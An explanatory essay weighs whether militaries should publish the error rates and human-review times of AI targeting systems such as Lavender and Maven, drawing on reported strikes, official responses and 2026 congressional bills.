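# Whether militaries should disclose human-review time and error rates of AI targeting

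## The reported Lavender figures and the military's reply

Modern armies collect far more surveillance than their analysts can read, and many now use decision-support systems to narrow it down. These systems gather, rank or suggest information, including possible targets, for a human who then decides. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, gives the usual reason for adopting them. Nobody could clean the raw feeds from cameras, radar and phones by hand, so machine-learning models search them for patterns and flag whatever looks relevant for the analyst, who stays in charge, at least formally. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve before anyone uses force.

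The value of a person's approval of an AI-flagged target depends partly on the system's misidentification rate and the review time. The misidentification rate is the share of flagged people or objects that are not what the flag indicates. It differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of all civilians examined whom the system wrongly flags. Review time is how long a person spends checking one flagged target before approving or rejecting it. The best-known figures for both come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously in April 2024 about a system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputes their account, so any argument over whether armed forces should publish such figures has to start from contested numbers.

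On paper, a flagged name goes through three people before a strike. An analyst checks the flag against the intelligence behind it. An authorized intelligence officer approves the person as a legitimate target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians. The dispute over Lavender is mostly about whether the analyst's check happened and what it consisted of.

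### What the officers reported

Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. By their account, the army knew this when it let officers adopt the lists without checking why each person had been flagged. One officer estimated that about 20 seconds were spent on each name, just enough to confirm that the target was male. The Guardian received the accounts before publication and ran a parallel report, reproduced in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported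 AI harms.

The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a long text of the original investigation, explains how the system reportedly worked. The army fed it data on known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Lavender learned the characteristics those people shared, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. B., a senior officer who supplied many of the details, said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets, and that 37,000 was a peak which depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broader definition, the system began flagging police officers and civil defense workers.

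The 10 percent error rate comes from a manual check, which is better evidence than an officer's impression. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system was right in 90 percent of cases. The army authorized sweeping use of Lavender based on that result. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate the error rate. If it contained 300 names and 30 errors, the 95 percent margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

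The article describes the 10 percent error rate in two ways that don't match, so it is unclear what the checkers counted as an error. One passage describes the sample as measuring a person's "affiliation with Hamas", while another describes the 10 percent as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing at all. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so many people were affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defense worker as correctly identified, and the share of civilians on the list would have been higher than 10 percent. Even under the strict definition, the mistakes that sources recalled were ordinary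 ones, such as flagging a militant's relative, a man with the same name and nickname as an operative, or someone using a phone that an operative once owned.

The 10 percent error rate also can't be safely applied to the peak list of 37,000. The staff drew their sample at whatever threshold applied that week, and a lower threshold will normally let in more mistakes. At a 10 percent error rate, roughly 33,300 people on the peak list would have been correctly identified as militants. The Guardian's report, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, cites prewar American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. Lavender would therefore have had to identify practically all of them, plus several thousand others who were Islamic Jihad members, new recruits or people the estimates had missed. That is possible, but a higher error rate at the peak seems more likely.

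The 20-second figure comes from one person, B., who said he spent that long on each target "at this stage", did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond being a stamp of approval. According to the AI Incident Database's text of the investigation, the check was to establish whether the target was a man, for instance by voice. The armed wings had no women in their ranks, so a female target meant that the system had probably made a mistake. The check could catch only that mistake. B. said the most common error was an operative having given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and in those cases a male voice would have confirmed the wrong target. B. also said that permission to bomb remained subject to an examination of collateral damage, so the total human time behind a strike was more than 20 seconds. But that later examination covered how many civilians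 would die alongside the target and did not recheck whether he was the right man.

The claims differ a good deal in how many officers stand behind them:

| Claim | Officers behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Lavender played a central role in the war | All six |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target in the early weeks | Two |
| A sample check found 90 percent accuracy | "Sources", without a count; B. is one |
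| The only check on a junior target was that he was male | "Sources", without a count; B. is one |
| The check took about 20 seconds | One |

The published accounts conflict on some points. The Guardian attributes the 20-second remark and another much-quoted line, that the machine "did it coldly", to two different officers, while +972 attributes both to B. The officers also disagree about timing. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the automatic adoption of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another source said that the army began tracking everyone on the list some weeks later, when ground brigades entered Gaza. So it is unclear how long the 20-second routine lasted, or how many of the 37,000 went through it.

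Some of the officers defended the system, which is some evidence that they were candid. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time and that the army should accept the margin of error. Later reporting carried by the NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, included the argument that automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants. This supports what the six officers said about speed and scale, but not their figures of 10 percent for errors and 20 seconds for review.

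### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject nearly all of the account. In its 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. It said military advantage and civilian harm must also be assessed for each target individually rather than by category.

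*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), first published in June 2024 and last updated on October 19, 2026, describes the chain of approval in more detail. Under a standard operating procedure that binds every intelligence officer, only a trained and authorized human analyst may identify a target, and an authorized intelligence officer must then approve the identification. The matter then passes to a wider group of professionals and finally to an operational commander, who decides on the strike; the people who identify targets do not make that decision. The IDF says that being in the Lavender database is never enough by itself to make someone a target, and that the tools make mistakes less likely because they give the analyst the most current intelligence.

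The military also answered testimony like B.'s directly in October 2026, when it responded to *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. According to Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), an Italian version of a Guardian editorial, the film uses interviews with 24 anonymous sources and builds on the earlier revelations in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) reports the IDF's objection that such interviewees worked in intelligence and usually know only the limited first stages of a much broader process. On this view, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name doesn't see the planning that follows or the earlier work, possibly hours of it, in which other analysts gathered, assessed and categorized the material in the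 database.

That point is reasonable for anonymous intelligence staff in general, but it applies less well to the 2024 witnesses. This is because two of the six, A. and B., had served in target operation rooms, and B. was describing the final check anyone made of a junior target's identity.

### Where the accounts collide

The officers say that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants, while the IDF says that it has no system that tries to predict this. Outside evidence favors the officers on this point. +972 obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI center of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit. According to the AI Incident Database's text, the colonel describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and says that the army used it in the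 May 2021 fighting in Gaza. His staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions. The article presents his system as similar to Lavender and does not prove that they are the same, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it has any such system.

Israeli officials have since moved closer to the officers' description. Ben Kimon (2026), in a Hebrew article on the technology behind the *NAZA* controversy, cites unnamed security officials who confirm that algorithms help to "incriminate" targets, the Israeli term for establishing that someone may lawfully be attacked. The officials maintain that even with the most advanced products, at least two people handle each target and a person looks at it before the strike.

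The IDF's and the officers' accounts of the analyst's check could both be largely true. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require and its procedures forbid, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks after October 7. An army can have a binding procedure that requires independent examination while officers, under pressure for more targets, just listen for a man's voice and move on. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, similarly found the accounts "at least partially consonant" and raised the question of whether anyone did second-line analysis and vetting before a name reached the team that handled the strike. RUSI also thought it much more likely that machines find patterns in the intelligence and humans create the actual target, and expected even that arrangement to speed up target production.

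This reconciliation only goes so far, because the officers described an approved practice, not soldiers cutting corners. They said that after the sample check, the army authorized them to adopt the lists and in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. If a commander issued that as a formal directive, it contradicts the IDF's account outright. If it was an oral instruction or a shared understanding, the IDF's description of its directives may be accurate but give little information about October 2023. In its updated text, the IDF refers to the regulations "in force" and notes that it revises the procedure as needed.

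### No official figure so far

The IDF could settle part of this by publishing its own numbers, but its statements include neither an error rate nor a review time. In its October 2026 text, the IDF says that the tools are never the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". If accuracy does not matter because a human always checks, then the safeguard depends on that check, but the IDF does not say how long one takes or how many flags analysts reject. The seven-point reply to *NAZA* that Ben Kimon reported earlier that month has no such figures either. Its closest figure is the "hundreds of incidents" that the military reviewed after strikes.

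The IDF's published replies offer no figures to counter the reported 10 percent misidentification rate and 20-second review time, though this does not prove that the real numbers are bad. If Lavender really is a database that makes no predictions, the IDF might say that it has no misidentification rate to publish. That would not explain the missing review time, since the IDF says an analyst examines every target. Officials do offer numbers when they want to rebut a claim. When an interviewee in the film spoke of approval for a strike expected to kill 500 people, a senior military source told Ben Kimon that the permitted levels reach only a few tens.

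Officials say that people make the targeting decisions. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, from September 2026, reports this assurance for Israel and adds that air force operations staff and military lawyers take part. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that humans make the final targeting decisions for American forces too. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article in +972, Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) objects that when approval takes seconds, a human signature tells us "remarkably little" about who is being killed. B.'s routine would also fit the official description, since a person approved every name he handled.

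## The case for publishing the figures

People who press militaries for openness about AI targeting mostly want to know what part AI plays. Neither the main campaign groups nor the members of Congress who signed joint letters to the Pentagon in 2026 explicitly asked for a misidentification rate or a review time. But their reasons for wanting openness are relevant to those figures, and in places support publishing them better than their demands do.

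### What the advocates ask for

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva in June, contains the broadest demands. The two main ones are made jointly with Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 civil society groups. They call on states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until proper rules exist, and to provide "immediate transparency on the role of AI" in their use of force and on its effects on civilians. To end the moratorium, states would have to make the systems reliable and traceable, and keep their speed and scale within what users can mentally handle. None of the recommendations specifically calls for publishing error rates or review times. But it is hard to see how a state could show that a system is reliable without an error rate, or that users can handle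 its pace without knowing how long they spend on each target.

Members of Congress asked narrower questions after a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. In a letter dated March 12, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and other House Democrats (120 in total, according to The National, 2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what role AI had in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. They asked whether humans review its output and "at what point". They also asked whether the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for finding and processing targets, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. Hegseth could answer these questions without revealing how long a review lasts.

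Forty-six senators went slightly further that month. They asked what human verification policies exist to evaluate the accuracy of AI-generated targets and requested a copy of the procedures (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). This comes closest to the subject of error rates. But a procedure only shows what a military requires of its analysts, not what they do, as the Lavender dispute illustrates.

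Others would work through Congress or require disclosure only after grave civilian harm. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for legislators to ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reviews the attempts to legislate. Brian Hudson, an independent journalist writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, wants a "civilian stop rule". After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would suspend the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and the approval process, and explain publicly what the system did. This would disclose AI's role in individual strikes but not its overall error rate.

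### From assurances to numbers

Hegseth gave the familiar assurance that people make the decisions when he told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN report carried by local station KTVZ. Like Israel's, that assurance would be true whether analysts spent an hour or 20 seconds on each target. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper's March statement at more length, including his remark that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Outsiders can't tell whether the time saved came from searching for targets, which may be harmless, or from checking them, which is not. Publishing review times would help show which it was.

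Only the military can supply the figures, because only the military can log its analysts' approvals or check a sample of the targets its systems flag. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says it is unclear how much human oversight there was in the Iran campaign, and argues that the public must still hold the department to account for how it adapts its processes to AI. Without official data, outsiders depend on leaks, and in Lavender's case the leaked review time came from one officer.

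People harmed by targeting mistakes are badly placed to ask for these figures. In 2019, near the Syrian village of Barisha, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applies machine learning to drone and satellite imagery, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm laborers and blew off the right arm of a third man, Barakat. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for seven years Barakat had no reason to ask about AI.

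Publication would also give commanders a reason to measure errors and review times. To report an error rate, they would need someone to check a sample of flags, and to report review times, they would need to record them. Without a duty to report, most of the pressure is for speed. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Hegseth calling the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". Hudson's stop rule is adapted from software engineering, where teams halt new releases once failures pass an agreed level, and it only works if someone counts the failures. The link between publication and measurement is the least certain step in the argument, since commanders who must publish a number also have a reason to make it look good, for instance by defining errors so that fewer count.

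One argument for publishing review times in particular is legal. Human Rights Watch points out that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and that what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. It argues that an army that chooses a faster, AI-enabled method can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse checking less. If that is right, the time analysts get per target is evidence of whether the army is obeying the law.

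### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), based on the civilian harm monitor's joint investigation with The Independent, reports that the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and that al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that did not mention the circumstances of the strike.

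Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, had told Bloomberg that same February that the military was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars and Maruccia (*The US Department of Defense is using ML algorithms*) both understood Moore to mean that algorithms had helped find the targets for the whole set of strikes. When the investigators asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

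If the second answer is correct, the first means little. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they do not cover the technology used to choose targets, so an investigation could easily find no sign of AI because nobody looked for one. Another office may hold a record that the spokesperson did not have. Either way, a military can't calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes until it knows which strikes used AI.

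Keeping that record looks feasible. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the US agency that had taken over Project Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Analysts would need to copy that disclosure into the file on each strike.

Al-Rawi's case gives weaker support to publishing a misidentification rate. If the car was a lawful target and al-Rawi was a bystander, the software, if it was used, identified the target correctly, and the rate would not include his death.

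### The school at Minab

The missile that struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter that 25 senators sent on July 13, 2026 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The letter also cites press reports that an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The system also carried warnings that the intelligence was dated, and commanders reportedly ignored them for "expediency", although the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The planners worked from imagery several years old that did not show a school, according to *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon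 Release Long-Awaited Report On U.S. Bombing* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

The Pentagon has confirmed none of this in a published report. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators started in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. They reportedly submitted their findings in April. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) described an attempt to force the report's release by withholding travel funds. The July letter demanded the complete investigation for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in October that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told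 staff it would not be released until after November 3 at the earliest. It was still unreleased on November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

AI's part in the strike remains unproven. Hudson writes in Foreign Policy In Focus that Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so it probably had some part in this one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also says the school was on an AI-generated target list. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame over-reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence and ignored warnings. But the reported failures are enough to explain the strike without AI, because a planner using a paper list with the same outdated entry could have made the same mistake. AI may have made things worse by ranking the entry higher or leaving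 less time to question it. The 25 senators did not mention AI in their July letter.

A published misidentification rate might have revealed little about this danger. If one target in a thousand was misidentified and that one was a school, the rate would be 0.1 percent, which would look excellent. A more useful figure would be how often planners went ahead despite a warning that the intelligence was out of date.

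### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven

The al-Rawi and Minab cases are single strikes. In November 2026 The Intercept, an American news outlet, and Airwars tried to measure an effect across a campaign. Using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia, they compared the two years before December 2017, when Maven's computer vision reportedly arrived there, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives the counts in the first three rows below. The last row divides deaths by strikes.

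| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in deaths per strike is less certain, because 1 in 7 of the earlier strikes is only about nine strikes, and the difference between 1 in 7 and a little over 1 in 5 could be due to chance in samples of this size.

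The comparison also cannot show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these decisions could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike without AI. The Intercept acknowledges these other factors, and Bot Mutiny describes the rise as following Maven, not as caused by it.

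Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right for Somalia, but the data can't rule out those benefits either, since harm might have risen even more without Maven. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told the investigators that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, and the Somali figures neither support nor refute that.

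Researchers still need a list of the strikes that used AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. With a list, researchers could compare strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules. They would have to account for commanders using Maven on different kinds of targets, but they could begin to test Palantir's claim.

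### Whether records should come first

One could object in all three cases that the public needs records and investigations more than published rates. A writer in Lawfare, a site on national security law, argues something similar about Minab, saying the problem was the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", not whether AI was part of it. On this view, the military already has the means to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. Publishing a quarterly error rate would not have connected the analyst's 2019 note to the targeting database.

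The objection is largely right about these cases. Al-Rawi's family needed a file showing how the military chose the car, the families in Minab need the finished report, and the Somali analysis needed a yes or no beside each strike. The capacity to keep such records also seems to be shrinking. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office says the combatant commands lost over 90 percent of their civilian-harm staff. A military that had to publish rates without those staff might well publish unreliable ones.

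Congress can make the Pentagon release some figures, though. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that admitted to those deaths in Yemen. So the Pentagon can count civilian deaths and admit to them when the law requires it, even in the year it was withholding the Minab findings.

Error rates could also cover mistakes that investigations miss. Investigations normally begin when somebody reports that a strike harmed civilians. If a system wrongly marks a man as a militant and a strike kills him, the military may record him as a dead militant, and nobody investigates unless someone outside the military can show that he was a civilian. Checking a random sample of flags, as Israeli officers described for Lavender, can find those mistakes without a complaint.

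## The case for secrecy, and disclosure short of publication

A military could run such checks and keep the results secret. Officials mostly maintain that kind of secrecy without publicly defending it. DefenseScoop (2024) described Pentagon officials as tight-lipped about which autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human input) had gone through the department's senior-level reviews, and how those reviews ended. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who supports more oversight, addresses the national security concern in her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The bill would require AI contractors to report security incidents to the Pentagon, but would protect details of vulnerabilities whose publication "could reasonably be expected to harm national security". Releasing error rates and review times can raise the same concern, depending on what a military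 discloses.

### What an enemy could do with the figures

An enemy who knows which conditions cause errors can create those conditions. If a system mistakes trucks for tanks under camouflage netting, the enemy can park trucks under netting, and the attacker will waste missiles. Worse, an enemy who wants to blame the attacker for an atrocity could move civilians to places where the system is likely to mistake them for fighters, so publication could cause some of the deaths its supporters want to prevent.

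This argument is much stronger against some kinds of release than others:

| What the military releases | What an enemy learns | How useful it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One misidentification rate for the whole year | How often flags were wrong on average | Slightly, because it does not show which flags or why |
| A rate for each type of terrain or sensor | Where the system fails | Very, for choosing hiding places and decoys |
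| A live rate for each unit | Which unit is struggling now, and whether a new trick works | Extremely |

Suppose a system flags 10,000 objects a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. An enemy puts out 100 decoys and the system flags them all. The yearly error rate rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, an increase that could have many causes. But suppose all the decoys are in the area of one unit, whose system normally flags 200 objects a month and gets 20 wrong. That unit's monthly error rate jumps from 10 to 40 percent, and if the unit finds its mistakes and publishes promptly, the enemy learns within weeks that the decoys work.

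A yearly rate can still be harmful if a force spends the year fighting one enemy in one desert, because it is then also the rate for that desert. Combining several campaigns, or waiting until the war is over, would be safer. Some figures for particular conditions are already public, such as the drop in Maven's accuracy in snow that Wilbanks and Chappell cite from early tests, but a military could reasonably refuse to publish current figures of this kind.

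Disclosing review times could help an enemy overwhelm the analysts. An analyst who spends five minutes on each flag can check 12 an hour, so ten analysts can check 120. An enemy who can trigger 200 false flags an hour will create a backlog or push the analysts to hurry. But the enemy would also need to know how many analysts are on duty and how busy they already are, which can't be worked out from an average review time.

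An average review time is also weak evidence of how fast a force can strike, since planning and flying take time too. The Pentagon has released better evidence of its speed. Wilbanks and Chappell cite a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted in June 2026, in a lawsuit against the AI company xAI. The officer wrote that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes.

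A better argument for keeping review times secret is that a very short one reveals a weak check. An enemy who learned that analysts spent 20 seconds on each name would know that a deception had to survive only 20 seconds of scrutiny. Even a yearly average would reveal this. Disclosure therefore carries a risk, but the risk is greatest for the armies whose reviews most need outside scrutiny, and an army could reduce it by lengthening its reviews before it publishes.

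### Unequal scrutiny and the law of war

An army that publishes its error rate also gives its critics a figure they won't have for its enemy, since an armed group that fires rockets at towns is not going to publish how often it hits the wrong people. Every form of release has this drawback, but secrecy doesn't avoid it either. The IDF has published no misidentification rate for Lavender, and people judge the system by the 10 percent rate that anonymous officers supplied. An official rate, presented with the rate for human analysts doing the same work, might be easier to defend.

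Commanders might also fear that a published number would become a limit. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former US Air Force chief information officer, raised a related concern in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He wanted controls that do not cause missed opportunities by constraining AI unnecessarily. He was discussing rules for using AI, not publication, and he thought AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

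The law of war does not require militaries to publish review times or error rates. It requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum review time. A commander with strong independent intelligence could lawfully attack a target that an unreliable system had flagged, so average figures cannot establish whether a particular strike was legal. These points show only that governments may keep the figures secret. Legislators can require more disclosure than the law of war does, as the US Congress already does for civilian deaths.

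### What the Pentagon already discloses

Section 1057 of the 2018 defense act requires the Pentagon to report every year on civilian casualties from its operations. For each operation that it knows or reasonably suspects caused casualties, the report gives the date, location, type of operation and estimated number of casualties. The main report is unclassified, but the Pentagon can put the rest in a classified annex. The report in which the Pentagon admitted to more than 140 civilian deaths in Yemen appears to be the latest of these, so the reporting seems to have continued after the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

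These reports give the place and date of individual mistakes, far more detail than a yearly error rate. But the enemy often already knows where civilians died, because its own people were there. It does not know how often a targeting system is wrong, so the precedent only partly supports the case for publication.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is a closer precedent for disclosing error rates. It reports every year on how weapons performed in trials, and publishes an unclassified version that sometimes includes reliability figures. More sensitive results stay in restricted versions. The office may soon have less to report, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

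Legal reviews of new weapons are a precedent for secrecy. Many states have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the United States does so under its own policy. No treaty obliges them to publish the results, and governments generally keep the reviews confidential. The usual reason, that lawyers need to give frank advice, justifies protecting a lawyer's opinion but not a count of errors.

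Congress requires the Pentagon to report some information about its separate senior-level reviews of autonomous weapons. According to ETO AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an entry in a database of AI laws, section 1066 of the 2025 defense act requires a list of the systems that officials have approved, refused or exempted from review, and those still under review. The reports go to the congressional defense committees and can be unclassified, with a classified annex. They cover autonomous weapons, so they exclude decision-support systems like Maven.

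### Delay, ranges and audits

The simplest compromise is to delay publication. If a military published its 2026 error rate in 2028, an enemy could not use it to find out whether last month's decoys had worked, and engineers would probably have changed the software by then. Delay helps less when a weakness lasts, such as poor performance in snow. It also makes the people harmed wait longer for information. Barakat, who lost an arm near Barisha, had already waited more than six years to learn that Maven had a part in the attack.

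A military could also publish a range, such as 5 to 15 percent, instead of an exact error rate. This sacrifices less precision than it seems to, because a rate estimated from a sample is imprecise anyway. If inspectors found 30 errors among 300 names, the true rate could easily be between 7 and 13 percent. Ranges protect secrecy less well for review times, since "under a minute" reveals a weak check about as clearly as "20 seconds" does.

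An independent audit could stop a military from defining errors so that fewer count, which delaying disclosure or giving ranges instead of exact figures would not. Inspectors with security clearances could draw a random sample of flags, compare them with all the intelligence now available, and read the review times from the system's logs. They might come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They could then publish only their opinion on whether the official figures were sound.

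Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when many human planners with different expertise develop a strike, they check one another's work, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. If he is right, checking how often the system's answers were correct is one of the few ways left to test it.

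A military could also split the results between a public report and a secret annex. The U.S. Senate's *AI Risk Ledger NDAA Amendment* (2024), a proposal for that year's defense bill, took this approach. It asked for a submission that was as unclassified as possible, and it would have had the defense secretary publish the unclassified part. The amendment covered AI-enabled targeting systems and the decision-support systems that aid them, so it would have applied to software like Maven.

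### What the 2026 bills would require

The 2026 proposals mostly rely on a different compromise, in which the Pentagon keeps records and reports confidentially to Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act explicitly mentions an error rate. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, the bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" of national security, but only if the system's error rate did not exceed that of a human operator performing similar functions.

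To apply this test, the Pentagon would have to measure human errors as well as the machine's, which would be useful in itself. But the test would not cover a system like Lavender, where a person approves each strike. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense act adopts Slotkin's ban without the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but removes the error-rate test.

Gillibrand's bill clearly covers decision-support systems, because it includes AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before approving such a system for use, a senior official would have to ensure that the Pentagon had tested it realistically, documented its known limitations, and set up logs good enough for oversight and investigations. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first deploying a category of these systems, with a summary of the testing. In extraordinary circumstances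 affecting national security, it could wait until 48 hours after deployment but would have to explain why. Because the duty applies to a category's first deployment, a later system in the same category might not require a new notice, even if it made more mistakes.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* goes further on records. It would require autonomous weapons and military AI, "to the maximum extent practicable", to record target selection data, decision logic and what human operators did, in enough detail for a review after the attack. The bill does not explicitly require times, but if the records showed when an analyst opened and approved a flag, an inspector could calculate the review time.

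Kelly's bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting systems. Staff would have to report cases where AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The repository would therefore include some errors that a human caught in time. The defense committees would get a classified briefing on trends at least twice a year.

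According to Liang, the Senate defense bill includes substantial parts of Kelly's proposal. The bill would require records of target selection data and logic, and a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository would be useful, but calculating an error rate would also require the total number of flags and a way to find wrong flags that nobody noticed, such as checking a random sample.

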